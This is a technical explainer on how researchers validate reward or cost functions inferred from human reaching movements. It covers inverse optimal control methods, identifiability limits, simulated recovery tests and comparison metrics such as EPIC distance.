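# How to validate a recovered reward function when the true one is unknown

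## What is a recovered reward function, and why can it not be checked directly?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function scores behaviour, with higher scores for better behaviour, and the one that IRL infers is called the recovered reward function. People who study movement mostly reverse the sign and call it a cost function, so the best motion has the lowest cost. They call the inference inverse optimal control (IOC), and it starts from a recorded motion and a model of the body or machine that moved. *The Inactivation Principle* (Berret, Darlot and colleagues, 2008) traces the idea to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked which quadratic cost a linear system minimises when it follows given trajectories.

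If the demonstrator is a computer program, researchers can read its code to find the reward function that produced the behaviour and compare it with the recovered one. A person's reward function is not written down, so researchers can only judge a recovered one by indirect evidence.

### From a cost to a movement

*Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of computational models of movement, gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee. The hand could take infinitely many paths to the cup, yet reaches look much alike, both across one person's repetitions and across different people. One way to explain this regularity is with a cost function, which ranks all the movements that would reach the cup. The theory is that the nervous system produces the movement with the lowest cost.

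Researchers build the cost from features, each of which boils a whole movement down to one number. For the feature called joint torque, they take the torque (turning force) at the shoulder and elbow at every instant, square it and add up the results. Other features do something similar with the speed or acceleration of the joints, the speed of the hand, the rate at which the torques change, or mechanical energy. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use seven features for a reaching arm. Each feature φ has a weight w, a number that says how much it counts, and the cost of a movement s is the weighted sum:

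C(s, w) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), with no weight below zero.

Doubling every weight doubles the cost of every movement but doesn't change how the movements rank, so only the ratios between weights matter. Researchers therefore fix the scale, for instance by making the weights add up to one. The ratios still have to be interpreted carefully, because the features come in different units. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) asked 20 people to touch a vertical bar at any height, with their eyes closed, from five starting postures. In the cost function that fitted most of them, mechanical energy had about ten times the weight of joint acceleration. Their contributions to the total cost were much closer, averaging about 40% for energy and 35% for joint smoothness.

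Once the weights are known, finding the cheapest movement is the forward problem:

s*(w) = the movement s that minimises C(s, w), subject to the constraints.

The constraints require the arm to start in a given posture, the hand to end at the target and the motion to obey the mechanics of the arm. Different weights on the costs can produce clearly different movements. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) solved the forward problem for a simulated arm made of two rods, each one metre long and weighing one kilogram. With squared torque as the only cost, the arm first swings backward and gains speed with the help of gravity. With hand velocity as the only cost, the hand moves to the target in a straight line.

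### From a movement back to the weights

In the inverse problem the movement s_obs is on record, the researcher assumes a set of features and a model of the arm, and the weights are unknown. One version asks for weights under which the recorded movement is optimal:

find w such that s_obs = s*(w).

The other asks for weights under which it is likely:

find w that makes P(s_obs | w) as large as possible,

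where P is the probability of the movement under some model of an imperfect demonstrator. The first version almost never has an exact solution, since sensors add error and people vary from trial to trial. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, point out that IOC methods agree on a perfectly optimal trajectory and part ways on a real one. How a method handles the mismatch is most of what distinguishes it.

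A bilevel method looks for the weights whose optimal movement comes closest to the recording:

w* = the w that minimises ‖s_obs − s*(w)‖².

It has two nested loops. The outer loop generates a set of weights, the inner loop solves the forward problem for them, and the outer loop then measures the distance between the result and the recording before generating another set. The advantage is that the search minimises a gap the researcher can measure directly, but the inner loop is slow. Berret and colleagues had to solve roughly 10,000 forward problems to fit their 20 participants, and trying a single set of weights could take a few minutes. The outer search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that fits better than similar sets but isn't the best overall.

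An optimality-residual method skips the forward problem. It rests on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that an optimum has to satisfy. The central one expresses the fact that, at an optimum, no small change within the constraints would lower the cost:

w₁∇φ₁(s) + … + wₖ∇φₖ(s) + λ₁∇g₁(s) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(s) = 0.

Here ∇ marks the rate at which a quantity changes as the movement changes, each g is a constraint in the form g(s) = 0, and each λ is an extra unknown that belongs to one constraint. Substituting the recorded movement for s turns every term with a ∇ into a list of known numbers. Only the w and λ remain unknown, and a computer can quickly find the values that bring the left side closest to zero. The residual is whatever remains of the left side at those values. The method is fast but highly sensitive to measurement noise. A small residual also doesn't guarantee that solving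 the forward problem with the recovered weights would generate a movement close to the recording, because the method never measures that distance.

Maximum-entropy IRL gives up the assumption of a flawless demonstrator. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to model the routes of taxi drivers. Written with costs, their model gives every possible movement a probability that falls exponentially as its cost rises:

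P(s | w) = exp(−C(s, w)) / Z(w).

Z(w) is the sum of exp(−C(s, w)) over all possible movements, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Movements of equal cost are equally likely, and a movement that costs one unit less is about 2.7 times as likely. The fit picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, and with those weights the average feature values under the model equal those in the demonstrations. A computer can calculate the sum for a road network. An arm has a continuum of possible movements, so researchers use a sample instead, and the result depends on how good the sample is. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) use a very small sample in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each round of their algorithm adjusts the weights, solves the forward problem, and keeps the adjustment only if the new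 movement is closer to the recording, which makes the method somewhat more like the bilevel approach. In a later variant of the model, each action can depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this variant as the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

### Why people supply no ground truth

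If the true reward were known, checking a recovered one would be straightforward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring inverse learning error. The researcher generates behaviour from the recovered reward, scores both that behaviour and the demonstrator's with the true reward, and takes the difference. An error of zero means that the recovered reward leads to behaviour as good as the demonstrator's. Because both scores require the true reward, the measure is useful only for developing a method on problems with known answers.

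A person cannot report the weights. A participant in a reaching experiment may be able to say that she was tired or in a hurry, but not how much squared torque she would accept to save one unit of squared acceleration. Neuroscience offers no way to measure the weights in the brain either. Mehrdad and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the precise link between cost functions and the variables the nervous system encodes is unclear. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* (2021), an experiment on seated reaching, notes that researchers have not agreed on which terms belong in the cost. Optimality is also only one theory of motor control. The review *Neuromuscular control* (2023) describes others, including the proposal that the nervous system simplifies its task by activating muscles in functional groups. It adds that optimisation can also produce such groups, so observing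 them does not show which theory is right.

Even if people do minimise a cost, its weights may change. Berret and colleagues cite experiments in which fatigue changed the balance between accuracy and economy in fast elbow movements. *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination* (2020) compares novices with experts on a fine two-handed task and concludes that the weights probably change as people learn. They may even change within a single reach, since people tend to slow down near the target. When Mehrdad and colleagues cut each reach into eight sections, each with its own weights, the average error on the training movements fell from 10.4 to 5.6 degrees of joint angle. That fits shifting weights, though extra free parameters would lower the training error in any case. Bečanović and colleagues remark that researchers assume fixed weights because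 even a fixed set takes so long to compute, not generally because they believe the weights are fixed.

The recordings pass through a simplified model of the body before any inference begins. Cameras track markers on the skin, and software converts the marker positions into joint angles. Researchers in these reaching studies don't measure joint torques but compute them from the equations for a model arm, typically two rigid segments moving in a plane, with masses and inertias from anthropometric tables. *Neuromuscular control* notes that a real shoulder can have up to nine rotational degrees of freedom, and warns that conclusions about control can be sensitive to such modelling choices and that limb mechanics differ between individuals. Berret and colleagues left opposing muscles out of their model arm and found that this made little difference for most costs, but more for the one that penalises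 neural effort. A recovered weight on joint torque therefore applies to the model's torque. If the model forearm is too heavy, every computed torque is wrong, and the inferred weights can shift to absorb the error. Even with a perfect body model and noiseless recordings, many different rewards could fit the same movements.

### The indirect tests

In a simulated-controller test, researchers choose the weights themselves, generate movements from them, and check whether the method recovers the weights. Bečanović and colleagues did this with their two-rod arm, adding random noise to the joint angles before trying to recover the weights.

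In a trajectory-match test, researchers solve the forward problem with the recovered weights and measure how far the result is from recorded human movement, preferably movement they did not use to fit the weights. Mehrdad and colleagues fitted weights to ten of a person's reaches from each posture, then tested them on that person's ten other reaches and on another person's reaches.

The remaining option is a physical robot, which either repeats the recorded motion or optimises the recovered reward. In a well-known example of optimising the reward, described by Arora and Doshi, engineers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from flight data, then used the resulting reward to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

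### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

The value of a good test result depends on how the reward will be used. For prediction, it does not matter whether the weights correspond to anything inside the person. A navigation service, for example, could use accurate route predictions without any view on what taxi drivers want. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, matching the demonstrator's average feature values guarantees equal performance "regardless of the actual reward weights". On taxi trips kept out of the fitting, their predicted routes shared 78.8% of the distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

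To explain behaviour, the features and weights must also describe a trade-off that the person really makes. Mehrdad and colleagues (2026) ask whether one cost function can both explain and predict human reaching, and they take its accuracy as support for a single principle behind such movements. That accuracy is weaker support than it might seem, because a rival cost can predict just as well. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), a composite cost missed the recorded hand positions by 5.5 centimetres on average, and a purely kinematic cost, which depends only on the geometry and timing of the motion, missed by 6.2 centimetres, a difference that was not statistically significant. An energy cost missed by 15.5 centimetres, so the comparison eliminated that candidate but neither of the other two.

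The choice can also depend on how the body is modelled. *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback* (2023) reports simulations of people handling a complex object. Minimising effort and minimising jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) at first gave distinctly different movements. Once the model included impedance, the limb's mechanical resistance to being pushed off course, both reproduced the human behaviour equally well.

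Berret and colleagues concede that a theory could be unfalsifiable if it lets the brain combine costs freely from task to task. They therefore restricted the candidates to eight costs with a physiological meaning, and used a bar as the target instead of a point because the candidates' predictions differ more when the endpoint is free. A researcher who only wants to predict reaches to a point could ignore the differences between candidates, but they matter to anyone who wants to apply the cost to a new task or a new body. Arora and Doshi consider this kind of transfer a main attraction of learning a reward. Two costs that agree on a human reach may send a robot with heavier limbs along different paths.

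## How many different rewards explain the same behaviour?

Infinitely many rewards explain the same behaviour, even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, because some changes to a reward don't affect the behaviour it leads to. A reward is identifiable if the available data could single it out, up to changes that make no difference.

In reinforcement learning, a state is the condition of the system at one instant, such as the angles and speeds of an arm's joints. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A recording of one reaching movement shows the policy only in the states the arm passes through.

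### Zero, scale and shaping

With a reward of zero for everything, all policies tie for best, including the demonstrator's. The zero reward therefore fits any behaviour whatsoever. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Leaving out the step numbers, every such reward has the form

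r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a).

Here s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. V can be any function of the state. A is a penalty that is zero for actions the demonstrator takes in state s and zero or more for all other actions.

Setting V and A to zero everywhere gives the zero reward. The other choices work too because, on average, each V(s′) cancels against the V of the following step, so the total reward over a whole task is the V of the starting state minus any penalties. The demonstrator incurs no penalties, so no other policy can do better.

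Ng and Russell suggested picking, from this large set, a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but the researcher chose to prefer a wide separation, and that choice adds no information about the demonstrator. In movement studies, all-zero weights would satisfy the KKT conditions perfectly for any recording, but the convention that the weights sum to one excludes them.

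Shaping is harder to exclude. Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to help a machine learn faster, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs to bonuses of the wrong kind. A bonus for approaching a goal, with no matching charge for moving away, makes it profitable to go round in circles. The safe kind starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state:

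R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. Over T steps, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the two on the right. If γ is below one and Φ is bounded, the first approaches zero as the task goes on. The second depends only on the starting state, which the demonstrator doesn't choose. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's total from a given start, so the optimal policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term can change the optimal policy in some task.

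Reaching experiments usually have no discounting (γ = 1) but fix the start and end of the movement, so the added terms again sum to a constant. For example, in a model arm without friction, the net mechanical work of the joints equals the change in the arm's mechanical energy, so it is the same for every reach between the same two resting postures. A researcher who included it as a feature could give it any weight without changing the predicted reach. A feature that also counts braking as effort depends on the path, so its weight can affect the predicted reach.

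Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding a constant to the reward at every step is also a case of shaping in a discounted task that never ends. But the constant affects behaviour once the demonstrator can decide when to stop. For example, a penalty per second affects a reaching movement if the participant sets its duration, but not if the experimenter does.

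Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, prove a version of shaping for the quadratic costs of control theory. It applies whenever a system has fewer controls than state variables. Arm models driven by joint torques meet that condition, since the state includes both the angle and the speed of each joint. For a mass at position q with speed q̇, we can subtract 2c·q·q̇ from any running cost and add c·q² to the cost of the final state. The integral of 2q·q̇ is the final q² minus the initial q², so the total cost changes by c times the initial q², whatever the controller does. For small enough c, both costs are valid and lead to the same motion from every starting state.

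Yu and colleagues then show how to get a unique answer. They fix the scale, assume that the final cost is a known multiple of the running cost, and require a positive value for an index they compute from the dynamics and the controller. The assumed multiple excludes the shaped alternatives. If that multiple is wrong, the method can still return a single set of weights, but they won't be the demonstrator's.

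### Features that rise and fall together

Weights also become ambiguous if two features measure nearly the same thing. For a single joint moving in a horizontal plane without friction, torque is the moment of inertia times the acceleration. Squared torque is therefore squared acceleration times a constant, so no recording of that joint can show which of the two the person minimises.

The smallest example that can be worked out in full has one state and one control:

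x′ = x + b·u, with cost x² + r·u² + v·(x′ − x)² at each step.

The state x is the distance to a target, u is the effort, and b is the distance that one unit of effort covers. The weight r penalises effort and v penalises large steps. The weight on x² is one, which fixes the scale. Because x′ − x = b·u, the two penalties merge:

cost = x² + k·u², where k = r + v·b².

The controller minimises the sum of this cost over all future steps. Call the lowest possible total from x p·x², with p still unknown. It consists of the cost of the present step and the lowest total from the next state:

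p·x² = the minimum over u of [x² + k·u² + p·(x + b·u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best action, u = −p·b·x / (k + p·b²). Putting this back gives the scalar Riccati equation, the one-dimensional case of the standard equation for controllers of this type:

p = 1 + p − p²b² / (k + p·b²), or p² − p − k/b² = 0.

Its positive solution is p = ½·(1 + √(1 + 4k/b²)). The next state is x′ = x·k / (k + p·b²), which simplifies to x′ = (1 − 1/p)·x, so a fraction 1 − 1/p of the distance remains after each step.

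| Weights (r, v) | k with b = 1 | p | Distance left per step | k with b = 2 | p | Distance left per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 5 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.37 | 0.27 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |

With b = 1, all three controllers take the system from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. So does the controller for any other pair of non-negative weights that add up to 2. Longer recordings and new starting points would not help, because they would show the same halving. The three costs also agree on every trajectory the system could follow, so a demonstrator's rankings of pairs of trajectories would not distinguish them either.

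With b = 2, the three controllers behave differently. Starting from 8, they reach about 0.6, 0.15 and 1.0 after three steps. Each unit of effort now produces twice as much movement, so the controller that penalises only effort takes bigger steps. The one that penalises only step size still halves the distance each time. Recordings at both values of b would give two equations for the two weights, which is enough to determine them.

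In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) give a general limit on how many unknown weights the data can determine. They study controllers that plan a few steps ahead, carry out the first action and plan again. If the cost has no linear terms, the policy multiplies the state by a fixed table of numbers, with one entry for each combination of a control and a state variable. The data can determine at most as many unknown weights as the table has entries. The scalar example has one entry and two unknown weights, so the data cannot determine both. Jin and colleagues also show that another observation adds no information if its state is a weighted sum of states already observed. In one dimension, a single observation away from the target therefore provides all the available information.

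The same problem appears in the KKT equation for a recorded arm movement. If one feature's gradient is a linear combination of the other gradients in the equation, many different sets of weights satisfy it. This also happens with a feature such as net work, which has the same value for every movement that satisfies the constraints, so its gradient is a combination of the constraints' gradients. In a real arm with several joints, a feature's gradient is more often nearly a combination of the others than exactly one. The weights then have a unique solution in theory, but a little measurement noise can change it greatly.

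Some studies avoid the ambiguity by assuming part of the answer. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work mainly recovered the state weights and took the control weight as given. In the scalar example with b = 1, a researcher who assumes r = 1 will recover v = 1. If the true weights are (2, 0), her answer is wrong even though it fits the behaviour perfectly.

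The target itself can be ambiguous. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) covers controllers that steer towards a target the researcher doesn't know. If the cost puts no weight on some direction, moving the target along that direction doesn't change the control. For example, if a person doesn't care how high her hand ends up, a target height can't be recovered from her movements.

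### What a perfect demonstrator hides

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what remains undetermined about the reward function even with unlimited data. Its results apply to tasks with finitely many states and actions and known dynamics, and they depend on what kind of demonstrator the researcher assumes.

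The reward is most ambiguous when the demonstrator is perfectly optimal. Even if we know every optimal action in every state, we can't tell how much worse the other actions are. Every reward in the family that Ng and Russell described therefore remains possible, except those that create new ties for the best action. Recorded trajectories provide even less information, because an optimal demonstrator may never visit large parts of the state space. The reward in those parts can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make them worth visiting.

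A demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known way reveals more about the reward than a perfect one does. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes A, which fits any reward that puts A above B. If instead the probability of each option grows exponentially with its value, as in the models behind maximum-entropy IRL, the chooser takes A 73% of the time at a standard noise level, and only a difference of 1 predicts that figure. Skalse and colleagues prove that the whole policy of such a demonstrator leaves only two ambiguities in the reward, shaping and a transformation they call S′-redistribution. The scale is also determined if the researcher knows the noise level. Otherwise, a difference of 2 with twice the noise fits equally well.

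S′-redistribution means moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. If a grasp succeeds half the time, rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure average 5, and so do rewards of 6 for success and 4 for failure. With a new gripper that succeeds nine times in ten, the first pair would average 9 and the second 5.8. An impossible outcome can have any reward without changing the average. The three costs in the scalar example differ in this way. With b = 1, one unit of effort can't move the system two units, so the cost assigned to that outcome doesn't affect behaviour until b changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that the recovered reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new dynamics differ from the old ones. The result applies only when the reward depends on the outcome of an action, because there is nothing to redistribute if it depends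 only on the state and the action.

Random behaviour can reveal a reward that someone is trying to hide. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) considers agents who don't want observers to learn their preferences, such as rangers whose patrols could lead poachers to the animals. An earlier algorithm tries to hide these preferences by making the agent's behaviour as random as possible while keeping the average reward above a set level. The paper proves that an observer with unlimited data, using maximum causal entropy IRL, would still recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly. This is because the randomness has the mathematical form that the observer's method assumes, so it reveals the relative values of the options.

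### A different goal or a planning mistake?

The results so far assume that the researcher knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all of a person's biases and limitations. The researcher sees only the behaviour that the planner and reward produce together.

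In the scalar example with b = 1, a controller that halves the distance at each step can have different values of k, depending on how far ahead it plans. If it takes the whole future into account, k = 2. If it considers only the next state, it minimises k·u² + (x + u)², which leaves k/(k + 1) of the distance, so k = 1. If it plans two steps ahead and replans after each step, k is about 1.62. An observer who sees only the halving therefore can't tell a far-sighted person from a short-sighted one who minds effort half as much.

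Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The negative of the true reward also fits when paired with a planner that does the opposite of what the original planner would do. Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the same planners can explain it there too. An assistant that knows the policy perfectly but nothing about the planner cannot guarantee a good outcome. Whatever it does, there is some reward for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

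Preferring simpler explanations may not rule out such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and by that measure the contrived pairs are among the simplest. One pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic description of a person has to include the strength of every bias, which they argue takes information the policy doesn't contain. This argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a realistic description, and program length also depends on the programming language. The ambiguity exists whether or not the conjecture is true, but if it is true, preferring simpler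 explanations would favour the wrong answers.

They conclude that researchers must make assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. IOC does this by assuming that the nervous system finds the movement with the lowest cost, or nearly so. For a practised reach to a cup, that is far more plausible than assuming a planner that does everything backwards. But it doesn't rule out moderate alternatives such as a short planning horizon, which can change a weight by a factor of two. Chirra and colleagues exploit this weakness with an algorithm that makes an agent take poor routes on purpose, so that an observer who assumes sincere planning concludes that those routes are valuable. In their experiments, it hid the reward better than adding randomness did.

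### Four grades of correctness

A recovered reward can be right to different degrees. From the strictest grade to the loosest:

| Grade | What the recovered reward gets right | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | how much each feature counts, apart from the overall scale | explaining a person's trade-offs, comparing people, moving the cost to a different body |
| Same ranking of policies | which of any two policies is better | scoring behaviour, choosing between imperfect plans |
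| Same optimal policy | the best action in every state | predicting movements from new starts, controlling the same system |
| Same motion in the recorded situation | the movement that the researcher recorded | describing or reproducing that movement |

Provided that the features and the body model are correct, each grade guarantees the ones below it. None guarantees the one above.

A cost that reproduces a recorded motion can still predict the wrong motion from starting points far from the recording. Jin and colleagues show that, for linear systems and costs without linear terms, all costs that reproduce the observed actions give the same action at any linear combination of observed states, even if the cost weights are wrong. The possible error at other states grows with their distance from these combinations. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*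 (2023) accepts any cost matrix that yields the true controller, and describes this as the best possible result when the true matrix is not identifiable.

A simulation by Jin and colleagues shows that a wrong cost function can still be useful for prediction. A controller that planned ten steps ahead generated the data. The researchers tried to recover three weights from a policy that could determine at most two, and the recovered weights differed from the true ones. They then used the recovered weights to predict what the controller would do if it planned only four steps ahead. The average error was 0.16, compared with 0.70 for a method that copied the observed policy. With two-step planning, the errors were 0.38 and 1.86.

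A learned reward can give the right optimal policy and still rank the alternatives wrongly. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward puts A first but C ahead of B. An agent goes to A under either reward, but if A becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the worst of the three. Skalse and colleagues give a more common reason to care about the ranking. Learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so the reward has to distinguish better from worse among the policies they do find. Their paper leaves open exactly which changes to a reward preserve the whole ranking.

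With b = 1, the costs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) rank every possible policy the same way, but they lead to different predictions for b = 2. Applying a cost to a new body therefore requires the right weights, or weights that differ from them only by scaling and shaping. Gleave and colleagues treat rewards that differ only in these ways as equivalent, because such rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics.

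How much a wrong weight matters also depends on what counts as failure. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and an engineer builds the controller for b = 2 from (2, 0). After three steps it is at 0.15 instead of 0.6, a difference anyone would notice in a recording. Under the true cost function, though, its whole movement is only about 4% worse than the best one, and the controller built from (0, 2) is about 1.5% worse. Errors of that size might be acceptable in a robot that only has to satisfy the person's preferences, but they would mislead a clinician who wanted to know whether a patient was avoiding effort or avoiding large movements.

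## What does a test on a simulated controller show?

A simulated-controller test shows whether a method can recover a reward when the method's assumptions are true. The researcher chooses the reward, so she can measure the error directly.

### The procedure

Take a model arm with two features, squared torque at the shoulder and squared torque at the elbow. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the true weights, for example 0.6 and 0.4.
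2. Solve the forward problem to get the best movement for those weights. Some researchers then add noise, to imitate a real recording.
3. Give the movement, the features and the arm model to the inference method, but not the weights.
4. Run the inference.
5. Compare the recovered weights, or the behaviour they lead to, with the true ones.

Psychologists do the same with models of learning and choice, and call it parameter recovery. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer on such models, recommends doing it before a study begins. If a simulated participant has a learning rate of 0.2, fitting the model to its choices should return a value close to 0.2. The primer also recommends repeating the test over a range of parameter values, because a method that recovers one value may fail on another.

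The simulated values should cover the range that real people might have. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models*, a study of how people judge durations, first fitted its models to the participants and based the simulated values on the spread of the results. This keeps the test realistic, but the range then comes from the fitting method being tested.

### Scoring the answer

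The most direct score is the error in the weights. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, define it as

e = the minimum over c > 0 of ‖c·ŵ − w*‖ / ‖w*‖.

Here w* is the vector of true weights, ŵ is the vector of recovered weights, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's Euclidean length. The factor c removes the overall scale, so the error is zero whenever the ratios between the weights are right.

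The size of the error depends on the units of the features. If the true weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the method returns (0.5, 0.5), the error is 0.20. Measuring the second feature in a unit 100 times as large would make its values 100 times smaller and its weights 100 times larger. The true weights would then be (0.6, 40) and the recovered weights (0.5, 50), and the error would fall to 0.005, even though the predicted movements would not change.

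A large weight error can also be harmless. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) reports a simulation of a system subject to sudden random shocks. Its method finds a cost function that gives exactly the demonstrator's controller, even though the weights may differ from the true ones.

Another option is to score the same sample of movements with both rewards and correlate the totals. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to every total does not change the correlation. Shaping does not change it either if all the movements share the same start and end, but it can distort the result badly if they start in different places. For a point moving along a line, Gleave and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.37 between two rewards that differ only by shaping. The correlation also provides no information about movements outside the sample.

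Inverse learning error avoids these problems by comparing behaviour under the true reward:

inverse learning error = ‖V^E − V^L‖.

V^E lists the total true reward that the demonstrator's policy would collect from each state, and V^L does the same for the policy learned from the recovered reward. Shahryari and Doshi (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, 2017) credit this error measure to Choi and Kim (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, 2011). Arora and Doshi explain that it is better than counting the states in which the two policies differ, because a single wrong action can ruin a task, while policies that differ in many states can be equally good. But the error depends only on the best policy for the recovered reward, in one environment, so it can be zero even if the recovered reward ranks all the worse policies wrongly.

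Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use a similar measure they call reward loss. For each new starting state, they find the best path under the true reward and the best path under the learned one, then calculate the difference between the two paths' true rewards. This compares the learned path with the best possible one, which may be better than anything the demonstrator did, so reward loss can show whether a method has learned the right reward from a flawed demonstration.

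### Comparing rewards without computing behaviour

Gleave and colleagues wanted a score that is unaffected by harmless differences between rewards but sensitive to differences that would matter under other dynamics. Their EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes shaping, then scale, and compares the rewards directly, without solving the forward problem.

To remove shaping, it replaces each reward R with a standard version:

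C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other, and E is the average over the draws. Suppose someone has shaped R with a potential Φ, and let m be the average of Φ over the random states. The shaping changes the four terms as follows:

- R(s, a, s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s);
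- γR(s′, A, S′) changes by γ²m − γΦ(s′) on average;
- −R(s, A, S′) changes by Φ(s) − γm on average;
- −γR(S, A, S′) changes by γm − γ²m on average.

These add up to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same standard version. To remove scale, EPIC takes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen sample of transitions (steps from one state to the next), and converts it to a distance:

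D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of zero, and exactly opposed ones have a distance of one.

The scalar example from the previous section shows how the scores can disagree. The true weights on effort and step size are (1, 1), the method returns (2, 0), and one unit of effort moves the system one unit (b = 1).

| Score | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight error, including the weight on x² | 0.63 | depends on units, and counts harmless differences |
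| Correlation of total rewards | 1 (perfect) | covers only the sampled movements, and shaping can distort it |
| Inverse learning error | 0 (perfect) | covers only the best policy under the present dynamics |
| Reward loss from new starts | 0 (perfect) | the same, and only for the sampled starts |
| EPIC distance | 0.10 | depends on the sample of transitions |

For the last row, x and u come from independent standard normal distributions and there is no discounting. EPIC detects the error because its averages include transitions that the system cannot make when b = 1. The two costs disagree on these transitions, and some of them become possible when b changes.

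Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough EPIC distance guarantees a small loss of true reward, even under untested dynamics. However, the guarantee is loose: with a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance multiplied by the typical size of the reward. The guarantee also requires the sample to include the transitions that the optimal policies would make.

A reward called Mirage illustrates this last condition. The task is to steer a point around a wall to a goal, and Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour and practically zero on an expert's transitions, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on Mirage collected a true reward of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

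The same experiment included two rewards learned by adversarial IRL, a method that trains a policy and a reward together. The policies learned this way collected −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as one trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards collected only −27.3 and −30.7. The EPIC distances, measured on random behaviour, were 0.57 and 0.78, large enough to indicate the problem. A researcher who looked only at the original policies would have concluded that the method had recovered the reward.

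### Why the scores stop at the simulator

All five scores compare the recovered reward, or the behaviour it leads to, with the true reward. EPIC can also measure the distance between two learned rewards, but both could be wrong in the same way.

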